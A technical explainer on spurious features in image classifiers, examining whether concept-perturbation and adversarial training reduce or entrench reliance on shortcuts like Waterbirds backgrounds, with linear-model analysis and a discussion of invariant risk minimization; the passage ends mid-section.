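# Does Making a Model Robust to Concept Perturbations Stop It Relying on Spurious Features?

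## Concepts, shortcuts and the question of robustness

A neural network that classifies images learns whatever patterns in its training pictures predict the right label, including patterns unrelated to the object it is meant to recognise. It can therefore score very well on pictures like those it was trained on and fail badly on others. One proposed remedy is to train the network to keep its answers stable when its internal representations of concepts such as "beak" or "water" are disturbed. This training may push the network towards the features that determine the right answer, or it may lock in whichever features the network already uses, including irrelevant ones.

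The Waterbirds dataset shows the underlying problem in a simple form. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built it by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. Seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds and every other species as a landbird. The water backgrounds show ocean or lake, the land backgrounds forest. In the training set, 95% of the birds of each kind sit on the matching background; in the test set each kind appears equally often on both. Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *SwordBench*, list the size of each group:

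| Group | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 2,255 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 2,255 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 642 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 642 |

A program that looked only at the background would label 4,555 of the 4,795 training images (95%) correctly, but it would get every image in the two small groups wrong. Real networks rely partly on the background. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a widely used image network, until it labelled all the training images correctly. Its average accuracy on test images, weighted to match the training proportions, was 97.3%. Its worst-group accuracy, meaning its accuracy on the subgroup where it did worst, was 60.0%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The worst group is usually one in which birds appear against the background that is less common for their type.

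The bird in these pictures is a core feature, which determines the correct label even when conditions change. The background is a spurious feature, or shortcut, which predicts the label in training but may not elsewhere. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, express the difference as a conditional independence, Y ⊥ X_S | X_C. Given the core features X_C, the spurious features X_S carry no further information about the label Y. For example, someone who can see that the bird is a puffin learns nothing more about the label from the sea behind it.

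Which feature is spurious depends on the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, points out that if the aim were to sort the same pictures by habitat, the background would be the relevant feature and the bird the spurious one. The correlation need not come from faulty data collection, since waterbirds do spend more time near water. An ordinary training run supplies images and labels but no definition of a waterbird, so nothing in it indicates that the model should not use the background.

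### Encoding a feature and relying on it

A network encodes a feature if someone can read that feature from its activations, the numbers its internal units produce for a given input. It relies on the feature if changing the feature changes the output. A network can do either one without the other.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and tested it twice. On the ordinary test images its worst-group accuracy was 73.8%. On birds against a plain grey background it was 93.7%. They then repeated the training without any mismatched pictures, so that bird and background agreed every time, and the two figures became 38.4% and 94%. A network that had only ever trained on grey-background birds reached 95.5%, so the shortcut-takers had learned to recognise the birds almost as well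 as they could have. They gave the wrong answer because the background outweighed what they had encoded about the bird. (These networks started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, which probably helped with the birds.)

In the opposite case, a network encodes a feature but does not use it. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) trained a skin-cancer classifier on images without the outline of a microscope lens, then examined it using images that had the outline. The early layers encoded the lens, but the later layers filtered it out, and the paper's method assigned it less than 1% of the importance in the last two. A linear probe, which is a simple classifier trained to read one concept from the activations, still flagged the lens. The probe's score rose as the researchers made the lens more strongly correlated with melanoma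 in the examination images, although the network never changed. A successful probe is therefore evidence that a network encodes a feature, but it provides very little evidence that the network relies on it. Establishing reliance requires changing the feature and checking whether the network's answer changes.

### How a network represents a concept

To change a concept inside the network, researchers need some idea of where the network represents it. For a single image, one layer's activations form a list of numbers, h, which is a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Concept space is this activation space, described by directions or units that stand for concepts. Researchers find those directions and units in three main ways.

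The simplest way to represent a concept is as a direction in the network's activations. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) introduced the concept activation vector, which works on a network that has already been trained. A person collects examples with and without the concept, runs both sets through the network, and finds a direction v that separates their activations. One standard method is to subtract the average activation of the examples without the concept from the average of those with it, then scale the result to length one. If h is an image's activation vector, the product v·h measures how strongly the concept is present in the image, and adding a multiple of v to h strengthens or weakens the concept.

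A sparse autoencoder needs no examples of a chosen concept. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite h as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes an encoder that computes ReLU(Wh + b), where W and b are learned numbers and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. A decoder then rebuilds h from the result, and a penalty on the total activation keeps most features at zero. People name the features afterwards by looking at the images that activate each one most. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) applied this method to CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. They expanded its 768 dimensions into 49,152 features and found some that respond to land or water backgrounds.

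The third option is to build the concepts in from the start. A concept bottleneck model has a layer in which each unit has a human label, such as "webbed feet", and the network must compute its final answer from those units. This makes it obvious which unit's value to change. The drawback, as Joseph and colleagues note, is that somebody has to choose the concepts beforehand and annotate the training data with them.

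Directions in particular often represent more than the concept they are named after. One cause is that networks can store several features in the same neurons. The small artificial networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) had more features than neurons, and in one regime the three most important features each had their own neuron while three others shared two. Another cause is that some concepts tend to appear together in the example sets. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2025) found that the directions for "beard" and "necktie" in a collection of celebrity faces are similar, because both mostly appear in pictures of men. Adding a necktie along such a direction may also add facial hair.

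This problem is severe in Waterbirds. When Zaigrajew and colleagues picked land and water pictures at random to find a background direction, they got directions aligned with the birds, because landbirds make up 98% of the training pictures with a land background and 15% of those with a water background. If the activation were simply a bird part plus a background part, the average difference between the two sets would be the whole background difference plus about 0.84 of the bird difference. Their remedy was to compare landbirds on land with landbirds on water, which keeps the kind of bird the same. That works, but the pictures it needs are scarce. The training set has only 184 landbirds on water, and only 56 waterbirds on land for the equivalent comparison.

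### Three ways to perturb a concept

A uniform perturbation adds a disturbance δ to the activations h while the label stays the same. δ can point in any direction, as long as its size stays within a perturbation budget ε. The size is measured by a norm. The l2 norm is ordinary length, l1 is the sum of the absolute changes across all coordinates, and l-infinity is the largest absolute change in any single coordinate. Usually an adversary picks the worst δ within the budget, which is the core of latent adversarial training.

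A targeted perturbation moves h only along the direction v of one chosen concept, to h + av for some number a within the budget, and again keeps the label. A counterfactual perturbation also changes one concept, but the label changes to match. For example, if the perturbation turns a landbird into a waterbird, the correct label becomes "waterbird".

The effect of the perturbation depends on what happens to the label. Suppose a picture shows a landbird in a forest and, for simplicity, the network's last step is a weighted sum with score w·h. Moving the activation h along the background direction v by an amount a changes the score by a(w·v). If training requires the answer "landbird" for every value of a, the reliable way to meet this requirement is to make w·v zero, which gives the desired result that the background has no influence on the score. In effect, the perturbation has produced a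 landbird on water, one of the two rare groups in the table.

The same activation can instead be moved along the bird direction, far enough that it represents a waterbird, while the label stays "landbird". The algebra is identical, but the network now wrongly learns that the kind of bird should not affect the answer. The best remaining predictor is the background, which is right 95% of the time in training. Holding the label fixed trains a network to ignore whatever the perturbation changed, and the procedure cannot distinguish a change to the forest from a change to the bird.

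Small movements along the bird direction are harmless, since a slightly odd-looking sparrow is still a landbird. The harm begins when the perturbation budget is large enough to change the true class. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues demonstrated this with changes to the input image in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020). They altered images enough that human labellers assigned a different class, but stayed within the range where the classifiers were provably robust. The classifiers still predicted the original class, which was now wrong.

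A mixed direction causes a subtler error. Suppose the direction labelled "background" also contains 0.84 of the bird difference, as in the calculation above. Then w·v is zero only when the contributions from the bird and the background sum to zero. The network can achieve this by ignoring both, or by using the background in reverse and treating forest as a sign of a waterbird. Neither is the intended result, which is a network that uses the bird and ignores the background.

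Counterfactual perturbation avoids the trouble with the bird by changing the label to match. Turning the landbird in the forest into a waterbird, with the forest unchanged, produces a waterbird on land, the group with 56 examples. The closest experiment perturbed pixels rather than concept space. In *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations*, Sadiku, Chitranshi and colleagues (2025) altered each image until a trained classifier favoured a randomly drawn target label, with a constraint that kept the result plausible for that class. They then trained a new network on the altered images with the target labels. Its worst-group accuracy on unaltered Waterbirds images was 76.05%, against 64.97% for standard training. Networks trained the same way on ordinary adversarial changes, without the plausibility constraint, scored between 56.58% and 63.04%.

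This is encouraging for counterfactuals, but it is an imperfect test of them. The first classifier's own predictions guided the changes, so there was no guarantee that they altered the bird and left the background unchanged. A proper counterfactual perturbation requires knowing which concept is core, and a useful targeted one requires knowing which is spurious. Uniform perturbation requires neither, so it would be very convenient if it worked.

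### The two hypotheses

The core-feature hypothesis holds that training a network to keep its answers under concept perturbations shifts its reliance from spurious features to core ones. On Waterbirds, it predicts that such a network will have higher worst-group accuracy than an otherwise identical network with ordinary training, and will change fewer of its answers when the background behind a bird is swapped. The hypothesis would lose support if the network became more stable under concept perturbations but background swaps changed at least as many answers as before.

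The entrenchment hypothesis is that perturbation training makes the spurious feature stronger or harder to remove. It predicts that a perturbation-trained network will change its answers more often than an ordinary network when the background changes, or will keep relying on the background for longer when both are trained further on pictures without the correlation. Evidence against it would be a network that relied on the background before perturbation training, relies on it less afterwards, and loses the remaining reliance at least as easily as the ordinary network.

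There are reasonable arguments for both answers. Moayeri and colleagues describe the prevailing view that networks are vulnerable to adversarial changes because they depend on spurious correlations that an attacker can manipulate. If so, removing the vulnerability should remove the dependence. Their own analysis supports the opposite answer because, under some norms, a network that spreads its weight across core and spurious features is harder to attack than one that uses only core features.

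The dispute is mostly about uniform perturbation, where the disturbance can go in any direction. The outcome then depends on which feature is easier to disturb within the allowed perturbation size, and that is not obvious in advance. By contrast, with the label held fixed, perturbing a clean background direction favours the core-feature hypothesis almost by construction, and perturbing the bird favours the rival hypothesis just as predictably.

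Testing these claims requires careful controls. Standard training of a ResNet-50 gave a worst-group accuracy of 60.0% in one of the studies above, 64.97% in another and 73.8% in a third, so a gain of ten points between papers may mean nothing. The length of training matters even more. Sagawa and colleagues stopped one standard run after a single pass through the data and got a worst-group accuracy of 6.7%, with an average of 93.8%. Perturbation training could lower worst-group accuracy merely by making the rare pictures harder to fit, so it is useful to swap backgrounds directly as well. The model must also have learned the shortcut in the first place. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) reports that three pretrained models, DINOv2, ViT and SigLIP, did not seem to pick up the Waterbirds correlation. If a network becomes less sensitive to both bird and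 background, the result supports neither side until someone measures which sensitivity fell more.

The same question arises for agents, which are systems that choose actions in pursuit of a goal. The corresponding failure is called goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal other than the intended one. Both goals lead to the same behaviour during training, much as the bird and the background usually predict the same label, so we can't tell from a good training score which goal the agent has learned.

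## A linear model of what perturbing concepts does

In a simple enough model, we can calculate exactly whether a uniform perturbation favours the bird or the background. Suppose that every layer of the network up to some point is frozen, and that each activation at that point stands for one concept. Only a linear head is still being trained, which multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. Many image classifiers end in a linear head, although their activations match individual concepts much less neatly.

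### An error term plus a penalty

Moayeri and colleagues analysed a setup in which the features X follow a Gaussian distribution and the label Y is a weighted sum of the core features plus independent Gaussian noise. The spurious features are correlated with the core ones, but their true weight is zero. The model predicts w·X, and for each example an adversary adds the disturbance δ, within a budget ε, that maximises the squared error.

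Without a disturbance, the absolute error on one example is |Y − w·X|. A disturbance δ changes the prediction by w·δ. If the budget limits the l_p norm of δ to ε, the size of this change is at most ε‖w‖_q, where ‖w‖_q is the dual norm of the weights and 1/p + 1/q = 1. The adversary makes the largest possible change in the direction that increases the error, so the worst squared error is (|Y − w·X| + ε‖w‖_q)².

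The remaining step is to average over all the examples. Let R be the root mean square error on undisturbed data. A Gaussian error of that size has an average absolute value of cR, where c = √(2/π), or about 0.80. Expanding the square gives the adversarial loss:

L(w) = R² + 2cεR‖w‖_q + ε²‖w‖_q²

The paper's theorem is this formula, slightly rearranged. R² is the ordinary loss, which is lowest at the true weights, where the spurious features have zero weight. The other two terms grow with the size of the weights. Training against the adversary therefore trades some accuracy for smaller weights, and the best compromise can put nonzero weight on spurious features.

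Moayeri and colleagues proved this for perturbations to a model's inputs. The proof doesn't depend on where the inputs come from, so it also applies to concept activations if we treat them as the inputs of the linear head. Freezing the earlier layers matters because training could otherwise multiply all the activations by a thousand, and a perturbation of fixed size would then have almost no effect.

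Only the averaging step needs the Gaussian assumption. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) uses the same dual-norm formula for each example in an arbitrary dataset and extends it to the usual classification losses. With these losses, the adversary reduces every example's margin (its score in favour of the correct class) by the budget times the dual norm.

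### Why the choice of norm matters

An l1 budget penalises the largest absolute weight, an l2 budget the ordinary length of the weight vector, and an l-infinity budget the sum of the absolute weights. These penalties affect a small spurious weight very differently.

The model has one core concept and one spurious concept, each with variance 1, and the correlation between them is ρ. If the head uses only the core concept, the penalty pulls its weight below 1. At the best such weight, shrinking it a little further would reduce the penalty by exactly as much as it would increase the error. The head's predictions then fall short by some fraction of the core concept. The spurious concept partly tracks that shortfall, so adding a little spurious weight reduces the error ρ times as much as adding the same amount of core weight would.

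Under an l2 budget, a small spurious weight barely increases the penalty, because adding a small component at right angles to a vector barely changes its length. Under an l1 budget, the spurious weight doesn't increase the penalty at all until it exceeds the core weight. In both cases, adding some spurious weight is worthwhile for any positive correlation, so the spurious weight appears as soon as the core weight starts to shrink.

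Under an l-infinity budget, a unit of spurious weight adds the same penalty as a unit of core weight but reduces the error only ρ times as much. Since ρ is below 1, the best model puts no weight on the spurious concept. If the spurious activation is scaled up by a factor of k, each unit of its weight reduces the error kρ times as much for the same penalty, so weight shifts to the spurious concept only if kρ > 1. With a correlation of 0.8, the spurious activation would need to vary more than 1.25 times as much as the core one.

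This condition follows from the theorem but does not appear in the paper in this form. It holds at every budget because the loss is convex and depends on the weights only through the error and the penalty. It also fits the simulations that Moayeri and colleagues ran with two core and three spurious features. They measured reliance by the spurious share, the sum of the squared spurious weights divided by the sum of all the squared weights. The share rose with the budget under l1 and l2. The model did not use the spurious features under l-infinity until the researchers scaled those features up.

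The paper explains the result as a game between the model and the adversary. If the model uses only core features, an l1 or l2 adversary uses its whole budget to perturb them, which leaves the spurious features undisturbed and therefore more useful. An l-infinity adversary can perturb every feature by the full amount, so ignoring a feature does not reduce how much it is disturbed. For large l1 budgets, the spurious share levelled off at the fraction of features that are spurious, which would be 60% with three spurious features out of five.

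Small budgets may have no effect. If the label contains no noise, the head can fit it perfectly, and that fit remains the best choice until the budget is large enough. For two concepts with a correlation of 0.8, the theorem implies that an l2 budget below about 0.48 standard deviations leaves the weights unchanged, while a budget above about 1.6 makes zero weights the best choice. Ribeiro and colleagues found similar thresholds in finite datasets with more features than examples. A null result at one budget is therefore weak evidence about other budgets.

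### Random noise on two concepts

Random noise is easier to analyze than a worst-case adversary and gives much the same result. Suppose training adds independent noise with variance u to each activation and keeps the label fixed. Because the noise averages to zero, it only adds u(w_C² + w_S²) to the expected squared error, where w_C is the core weight and w_S the spurious weight. This is the penalty used in ridge regression, a standard method for keeping weights small. *Training with noise is equivalent to Tikhonov regularization* is the classic reference for the general version, which covers neural networks.

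Now let the two concepts have variance 1 and correlation 0.8, and let the label equal the core concept exactly. Khani and Liang (2019), in *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups*, give the general formula for the best weights, (Σ + U)⁻¹Σβ. Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the clean features, U is that of the noise, and β holds the true weights, which in this example are (1, 0). The formula gives:

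| Noise variance on both concepts | Core weight | Spurious weight | Spurious share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.25 | 18% |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.19 | 31% |

Without noise, using the background doesn't improve the head's predictions. Noise makes the core activation an unreliable measure of the core concept. The spurious activation is also a noisy measure, but of a correlated concept and with independent noise, so combining the two activations works better than relying on one.

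Using the spurious concept increases error when its correlation with the core concept breaks. The head in the middle row uses both concepts, while a head trained under the same noise but restricted to the core concept gives it a weight of 0.67. On noisy data, the two-concept head has a squared error of 0.27 and the core-only head 0.33, so minimizing training error leads to using both concepts. On clean data with the correlation intact, the errors are 0.09 and 0.11. If the core and spurious concepts become independent, the two-concept head's error triples to 0.28, while the core-only head's stays at 0.11. Moayeri and colleagues found the same pattern in their simulations. The model with access to all the features was sometimes better and sometimes worse on ordinary data, but it was consistently more vulnerable when the spurious correlations changed.

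Training against a worst-case l2 adversary gives weights on the same path as training with random noise. The adversarial loss depends only on the error and the length of the weight vector, and ridge regression finds the lowest error for each length. In this example, an l2 budget of about 0.91 gives the same weights as noise with variance 0.5. The spurious share never exceeds 39% on this path, and it approaches that limit as the weights shrink towards zero.

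The table also shows that the spurious share keeps rising with the noise variance, while the spurious weight peaks at 0.25, when the variance is 0.6, and then shrinks along with the other weights. For a classifier that checks whether the score is above or below zero, only the ratio between the weights matters. For a model that predicts a number, the size of the spurious weight matters, so swapping the background has less effect at a noise variance of 2 than at 0.5. Anyone measuring reliance should therefore say whether they mean the share or the weight.

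Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, proved a version of this rise and fall for ridge regression with many features. They measure spurious reliance by replacing the core part of an input with one from an unrelated example, such as by putting a truck where the boat was, and checking how far the output still follows the original label. This measure is zero on average without a penalty, rises as the penalty grows, and eventually falls back towards zero. With enough training data, the penalty that gives the lowest error on ordinary test data lies in the range where reliance is still rising. Someone who tunes the penalty on data with the correlation intact will therefore end up with some spurious reliance, but will see only the improvement in test error.

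They also found that a two-layer neural network relied on spurious features even with almost no penalty. To explain this, they analysed a simpler model, in which a fixed random layer comes before a trained linear one. When this model has far more parameters than examples, it behaves like ridge regression with a positive penalty, even without an explicit one. The clean split of 1 and 0 in the first row of the table is therefore an idealised starting point for a real network.

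### When the network encodes the core concept poorly

So far, the unperturbed activations have encoded both concepts exactly. Suppose instead that they encode the background exactly but the bird with an error of variance 0.5. The correlation is still 0.8 and the label still equals the true core concept.

| Noise variance added in training | Core weight | Spurious weight | Spurious share |
|---|---|---|---|
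| None | 0.42 | 0.47 | 55% |
| 0.5 on both concepts | 0.36 | 0.34 | 46% |
| 2 on the spurious concept only | 0.61 | 0.10 | 3% |
| 2 on the core concept only | 0.13 | 0.70 | 97% |

The head now relies heavily on the spurious concept before any perturbation, because the background carries information about the bird that the blurred bird activation lacks. Adding noise to both concepts reduces the spurious share from 55% to 46%, whereas the same noise raised it from 0% to 18% when the concepts were perfectly encoded.

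A single formula covers all of these cases. Let u_C be the total error variance on the core activation, including both encoding error and added noise, and let u_S be the same for the spurious one. Then:

w_S / w_C = ρu_C / (1 − ρ² + u_S)

Disturbing the core concept always increases relative reliance on the spurious one, and disturbing the spurious concept always decreases it, unless it was already zero. Disturbing both equally moves the ratio towards ρ. This raises the ratio if the network encodes the core concept with an error below 1 − ρ² (0.36 in this example) and lowers it if the error is above that.

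In this model, which hypothesis is right depends on the direction of the perturbation and how well the network encodes the core concept. With equal noise, the core-feature hypothesis is right if the network encodes the core concept badly, and the entrenchment hypothesis is right if it encodes the concept well. This is a drawback of using uniform perturbation as a remedy, because it does the most harm to the networks that least needed help. Even when it helps, it never lowers the share below 39%, while the targeted noise in the table lowers it to 3%.

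An l-infinity adversary has a different effect again, because its penalty on the sum of the weights shrinks the spurious weight faster as the budget grows. The theorem's formula still applies to the poorly encoded case, starting from the unperturbed weights of 0.42 and 0.47. The spurious weight reaches zero at a budget of about 0.86, when the core weight is still 0.29. The head then uses only the core concept until the core weight also reaches zero, at a budget of about 1.25. The core weight lasts longer because the core activation, despite its error, still has the higher covariance with the label, 1 against 0.8. If the spurious activation were scaled up by a factor of more than 1.25, the spurious weight would reach zero last instead.

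Some evidence from real data supports the last row of the table. Khani and Liang took datasets on crime rates, law students' grades and school pupils' grades, and added noise to every feature except the one recording race or sex. In the datasets where the groups had different averages, adding more noise increased the weight on that feature. Statisticians call a closely related effect "regularization-induced confounding", the term used in *Regularization and confounding in linear regression for treatment effect estimation* (2016). If an analyst shrinks the weights of the control variables but not that of a treatment correlated with them, the estimated treatment effect includes some of the controls' effects.

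There is also a theoretical argument that penalising the weights can have the opposite effect and make a model more causal. In *Causal Regularization*, Janzing (2019) studied regression where an unobserved common cause influences both the features and the label. Ordinary regression then gives the wrong causal weights even with unlimited data. In Janzing's model, this error has the same statistical form as the error from overfitting a small sample, so ridge regression and lasso (which penalises the sum of absolute weights) reduce both. Janzing asks readers not to quote the result without its strong assumptions. The main one is that the hidden causes act through randomly drawn coefficients.

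This is consistent with the theorem of Moayeri and colleagues. In their model the unpenalised weights are already correct, so a penalty can only make them worse, whereas in Janzing's the weights are wrong and a penalty can improve them, as it did with the poorly encoded bird. The improvement isn't guaranteed, however. *Interpolation and Regularization for Causal Learning* (2022) found that the best penalty depends on the strength and sign of the confounding. In some cases the best penalty for causal learning is weaker than the best one for prediction, and with strong confounding it is infinite, which amounts to discarding the observational data.

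### Classification and separability

The regression model can explain why l-infinity adversarial training would make a model ignore a spurious feature, but not why it would reduce reliance below the level of ordinary training. Moayeri and colleagues saw this reduction in a few of their trained networks and left it for future work. When core features are perfectly observed, ordinary regression has no spurious reliance to reduce, but ordinary classification can still rely on spurious features.

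In *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) use a label of either +1 or −1. The core attribute always matches the label, and the spurious attribute matches it with probability ζ, so ζ = 0.95 corresponds to the proportions in Waterbirds. Each attribute produces a group of activations with Gaussian noise around one of two centres, μ or −μ. An attribute is easier to read when its centres are further apart relative to the noise. They measure this by the separability m = μᵀΣ⁻¹μ, where Σ is the covariance of the noise, and write m₁ for the core attribute and m₂ for the spurious attribute.

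Even the best linear classifier uses the background. With ζ = 0.95 and both separabilities equal to 4, the paper's equations give the spurious feature about 0.32 times the weight of the core one. Accuracy is 99.4% when the background matches and 90.4% when it doesn't. A classifier that used only the core feature would be 97.7% accurate in both cases, but it would do worse in training because matching examples are 19 times as common as mismatched ones.

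Standard adversarial training is hard to analyse because it recalculates the perturbations at every step. Wang and colleagues replaced it with a two-stage proxy. They fit a classifier on clean data, perturb every training example in the direction that most worsens that classifier's predictions, and then fit a new classifier on the perturbed examples. They evaluate both classifiers on clean, balanced data, where the spurious attribute matches the label half the time. If the second classifier is more accurate than the first, the perturbations have reduced the harm from the spurious correlation.

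The outcome depended on the norm, the strength of the correlation and the two separabilities:

- With a moderate correlation, l-infinity perturbations improved balanced accuracy over a broad range of separabilities.
- With a severe correlation, they improved it when the core feature was the more separable one (m₁ > m₂).
- With a severe correlation and a more separable spurious feature, both l2 and l-infinity perturbations could reduce it.

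In the simulations, l2 perturbations produced a few improvements, but these did not persist in neighbouring settings, and the paper attributes them to noise.

The paper's set-up also suggests why the norms differ, at least for small budgets and one activation per concept. The perturbation pushes all the training examples towards the decision boundary. The number of borderline cases grows by a larger proportion among examples with matching backgrounds, so training accuracy comes to depend more on them, and the best classifier shifts weight to the background. A small l2 budget has only this effect. An l-infinity budget also disturbs each activation by the same amount, however little the classifier uses it, which discourages small weights. If the background's weight is small compared with the bird's, this second effect can outweigh the pull towards the background. A moderate correlation and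 a highly separable core feature both keep the background's relative weight small, which fits the regimes where Wang and colleagues found improvements.

Moayeri and colleagues checked the calculations by training linear classifiers on synthetic two-dimensional data, first with the two-stage proxy and then with standard adversarial training. The patterns agreed, which is good evidence that the proxy captures the direction of the effect in this setting, but weaker evidence that it captures the size. The theoretical maps use a budget of 0.01 where the noise has a standard deviation of 1, so they describe the response to a very small perturbation, whereas the simulations cover a range of budgets, including ones large enough for the spurious share to level off.

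### Where the linear model stops applying

All of these results assume that core and spurious features occupy separate activations. Moayeri and colleagues list this assumption among their limitations, and it matters a great deal for targeted perturbation. In the earlier example with perfectly encoded concepts, the head correctly gives the background no weight. If a researcher adds noise with variance 2 along a direction labelled "background" that also contains 0.84 of the bird, as the crude Waterbirds direction did, the best weights become 0.95 on the bird and −0.41 on the background. The head then uses the background in reverse, and the spurious share rises from 0% to 16%.

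The choice of norm also depends on whether each concept has its own activation. Rotating the axes preserves the l2 norm but can change the l1 and l-infinity norms. If each concept is spread over hundreds of neurons, an l-infinity limit on each neuron is not an l-infinity limit on each concept, and the condition kρ > 1 no longer applies.

A trained network is also not a linear head on fixed features. For a nonlinear network, *Staying on the Manifold* (2025) describes how input noise penalises the slope of the network's output around each training example. A network can flatten its output near the training data in many ways, which need not involve the trade between two weights that drives the examples above. The features themselves also change during training. In the nonlinear model of *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026), the spurious feature competes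 with the core one and eventually suppresses it, so the shortcut may itself cause the encoding error that the worked example treats as given. Networks' tendency to learn simple features first would add to this suppression.

The experiments by Wang and colleagues use only synthetic data, partly because separability is hard to measure in real images. The encoding error in the worked example is also hard to measure in practice. The tipping point of 0.36 is easy to calculate because the example's numbers were chosen, but to predict which way uniform noise will push a real network, a researcher would need to know how well the network encodes the core concept, on the same scale as the perturbation.

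Finally, the linear model can test only half of the entrenchment hypothesis. It shows when perturbation training makes a head rely more on a spurious feature, but not whether that reliance becomes harder to remove. A linear head with a convex loss and a single best solution will reach that solution from any starting point, so if it trains to convergence on new data without the correlation, its earlier perturbation training doesn't affect the result. A deep network's starting point can affect where it ends up, so we need experiments to find out whether the reliance persists there.

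## Invariance learning and the information it needs

Targeted noise worked in the linear model because the example specified which concept was spurious. An ordinary training set doesn't include this information, so invariance learning tries to get it from data collected under several conditions. If a correlation changes across conditions, it is probably spurious.

### Invariant risk minimization

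In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) turned this idea into a training objective. Their running example is a classifier for cows and camels. Suppose cows stand on green pasture in 80% of the cow pictures from one country and 90% of those from another. The link between pasture and cows is strong in both collections but varies in strength, while a cow's shape identifies it equally well in both. Shuffling the collections together hides this variation. Each collection is called an environment.

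Let the label Y equal a cause X₁ plus noise, where X₁ and the noise both have variance σ², and let X₂ equal Y plus noise of variance 1. The best weights for predicting Y from both features depend on σ². In an environment where σ² is 10, they are 0.09 on X₁ and 0.91 on X₂. Where σ² is 20, they are 0.05 and 0.95. A model that uses X₁ alone has a best weight of 1 in both environments, and it keeps working if someone later interferes with X₂.

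The method, usually shortened to IRM, splits a model into a representation Φ, which turns the input into features, and a classifier w on top. With R^e as the average loss in environment e, the objective is:

minimise Σₑ R^e(w∘Φ), subject to w being the best possible classifier on Φ in every training environment

In other words, refitting the classifier in any one environment would not improve the model there. For the usual losses, a given value of Φ(X) must therefore have the same average label in every environment. A representation that includes the pasture fails this condition, because green pixels indicate a cow more reliably in one country than in the other.

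Moving between environments therefore acts like a targeted perturbation. It changes the link between pasture and label but not the link between the cow's shape and label. Researchers don't have to identify pasture as the spurious feature, but they do have to collect environments in which its link to the label varies and record which environment each picture came from.

The constraint puts one optimisation problem inside another, which is hard to solve. Arjovsky and colleagues replaced it with a penalty, in a version called IRMv1:

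minimise Σₑ [ R^e(Φ) + λ · (dR^e(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1)² ]

Here Φ outputs the prediction itself, w is a single number fixed at 1, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The derivative is zero if scaling the predictions slightly up or down would not reduce the loss in that environment.

They tested this on handwritten digits. They gave the digits 0 to 4 one label and 5 to 9 the other, then flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so a model that reads the digits perfectly is right 75% of the time. They also coloured each image red or green. The colour matched the final label in 80% of images in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment.

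| Training method | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey digits | 73.5% | 73.0% |

IRM recovered most of the accuracy of a model that never saw the colours. However, *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) points out that Arjovsky and colleagues chose the IRM network's settings partly by its accuracy in the test environment. When Kamath and colleagues repeated the experiment with random settings and a squared loss, IRMv1 still clearly beat ordinary training. But the network that scored best on the training objective did worse in the test environment than a model that always outputs zero.

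### How many environments are enough

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyses a model in which the core features have the same relationship to the label in every environment, while each spurious feature's relationship to the label varies. If the input is a linear mixture of these features, IRM recovers the right predictor only when there are more environments than spurious features. Otherwise, its best solution uses spurious features and has a lower training loss than the model that ignores them.

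This happens because several unstable features can add up to a stable one. Suppose the greenness and brightness of the background are both associated with cows, each with noise of variance 1. Their average values for cows are 2 and 1 in the first environment, and 1 and 2 in the second. For camels, the averages are the same but negative. Neither feature has a stable link to the label, but their sum averages 3 for cows in both environments and predicts the label equally well in each, so IRM does not rule it out. In a new environment where both averages for cows are −1, the sum would point to the wrong animal. A third training environment would normally expose the problem, but the background of a real photo can vary in far more than two ways.

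Arjovsky and colleagues had already proved that, in the linear case, it is enough for the number of environments to grow with the size of the input. They considered this theorem pessimistic, since two environments had been enough for the coloured digits. Two may have been enough there because colour is a single spurious feature.

For nonlinear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a predictor that matches the ideal one on almost all the training data but uses the spurious features on inputs far from any training environment. Its IRM penalty is tiny, so it scores almost the same as the ideal predictor on the objective. If the spurious correlations reverse strongly enough, the constructed predictor gets nearly every example wrong. The construction proves that the objective permits such a predictor, but not that ordinary optimisation would find it.

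Any guarantee about unseen environments also depends on how they relate to the training environments. Kamath and colleagues proved that for inputs with finitely many values, two training environments are almost always enough if the probabilities vary analytically between environments, meaning that how they vary over a small range determines how they vary everywhere. If the probabilities vary only continuously, even infinitely many training environments may not be enough.

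### A penalty that can increase reliance

Kamath and colleagues also found a case in which the practical version of IRM increases reliance on the spurious feature. They reduced each coloured digit to two bits, one for its class and one for its colour, each equal to +1 or −1. The digit bit matches the label 90% of the time in every environment. The colour bit matches the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 75% in the other and 10% in the test environment. The digit is therefore the better predictor in both training environments.

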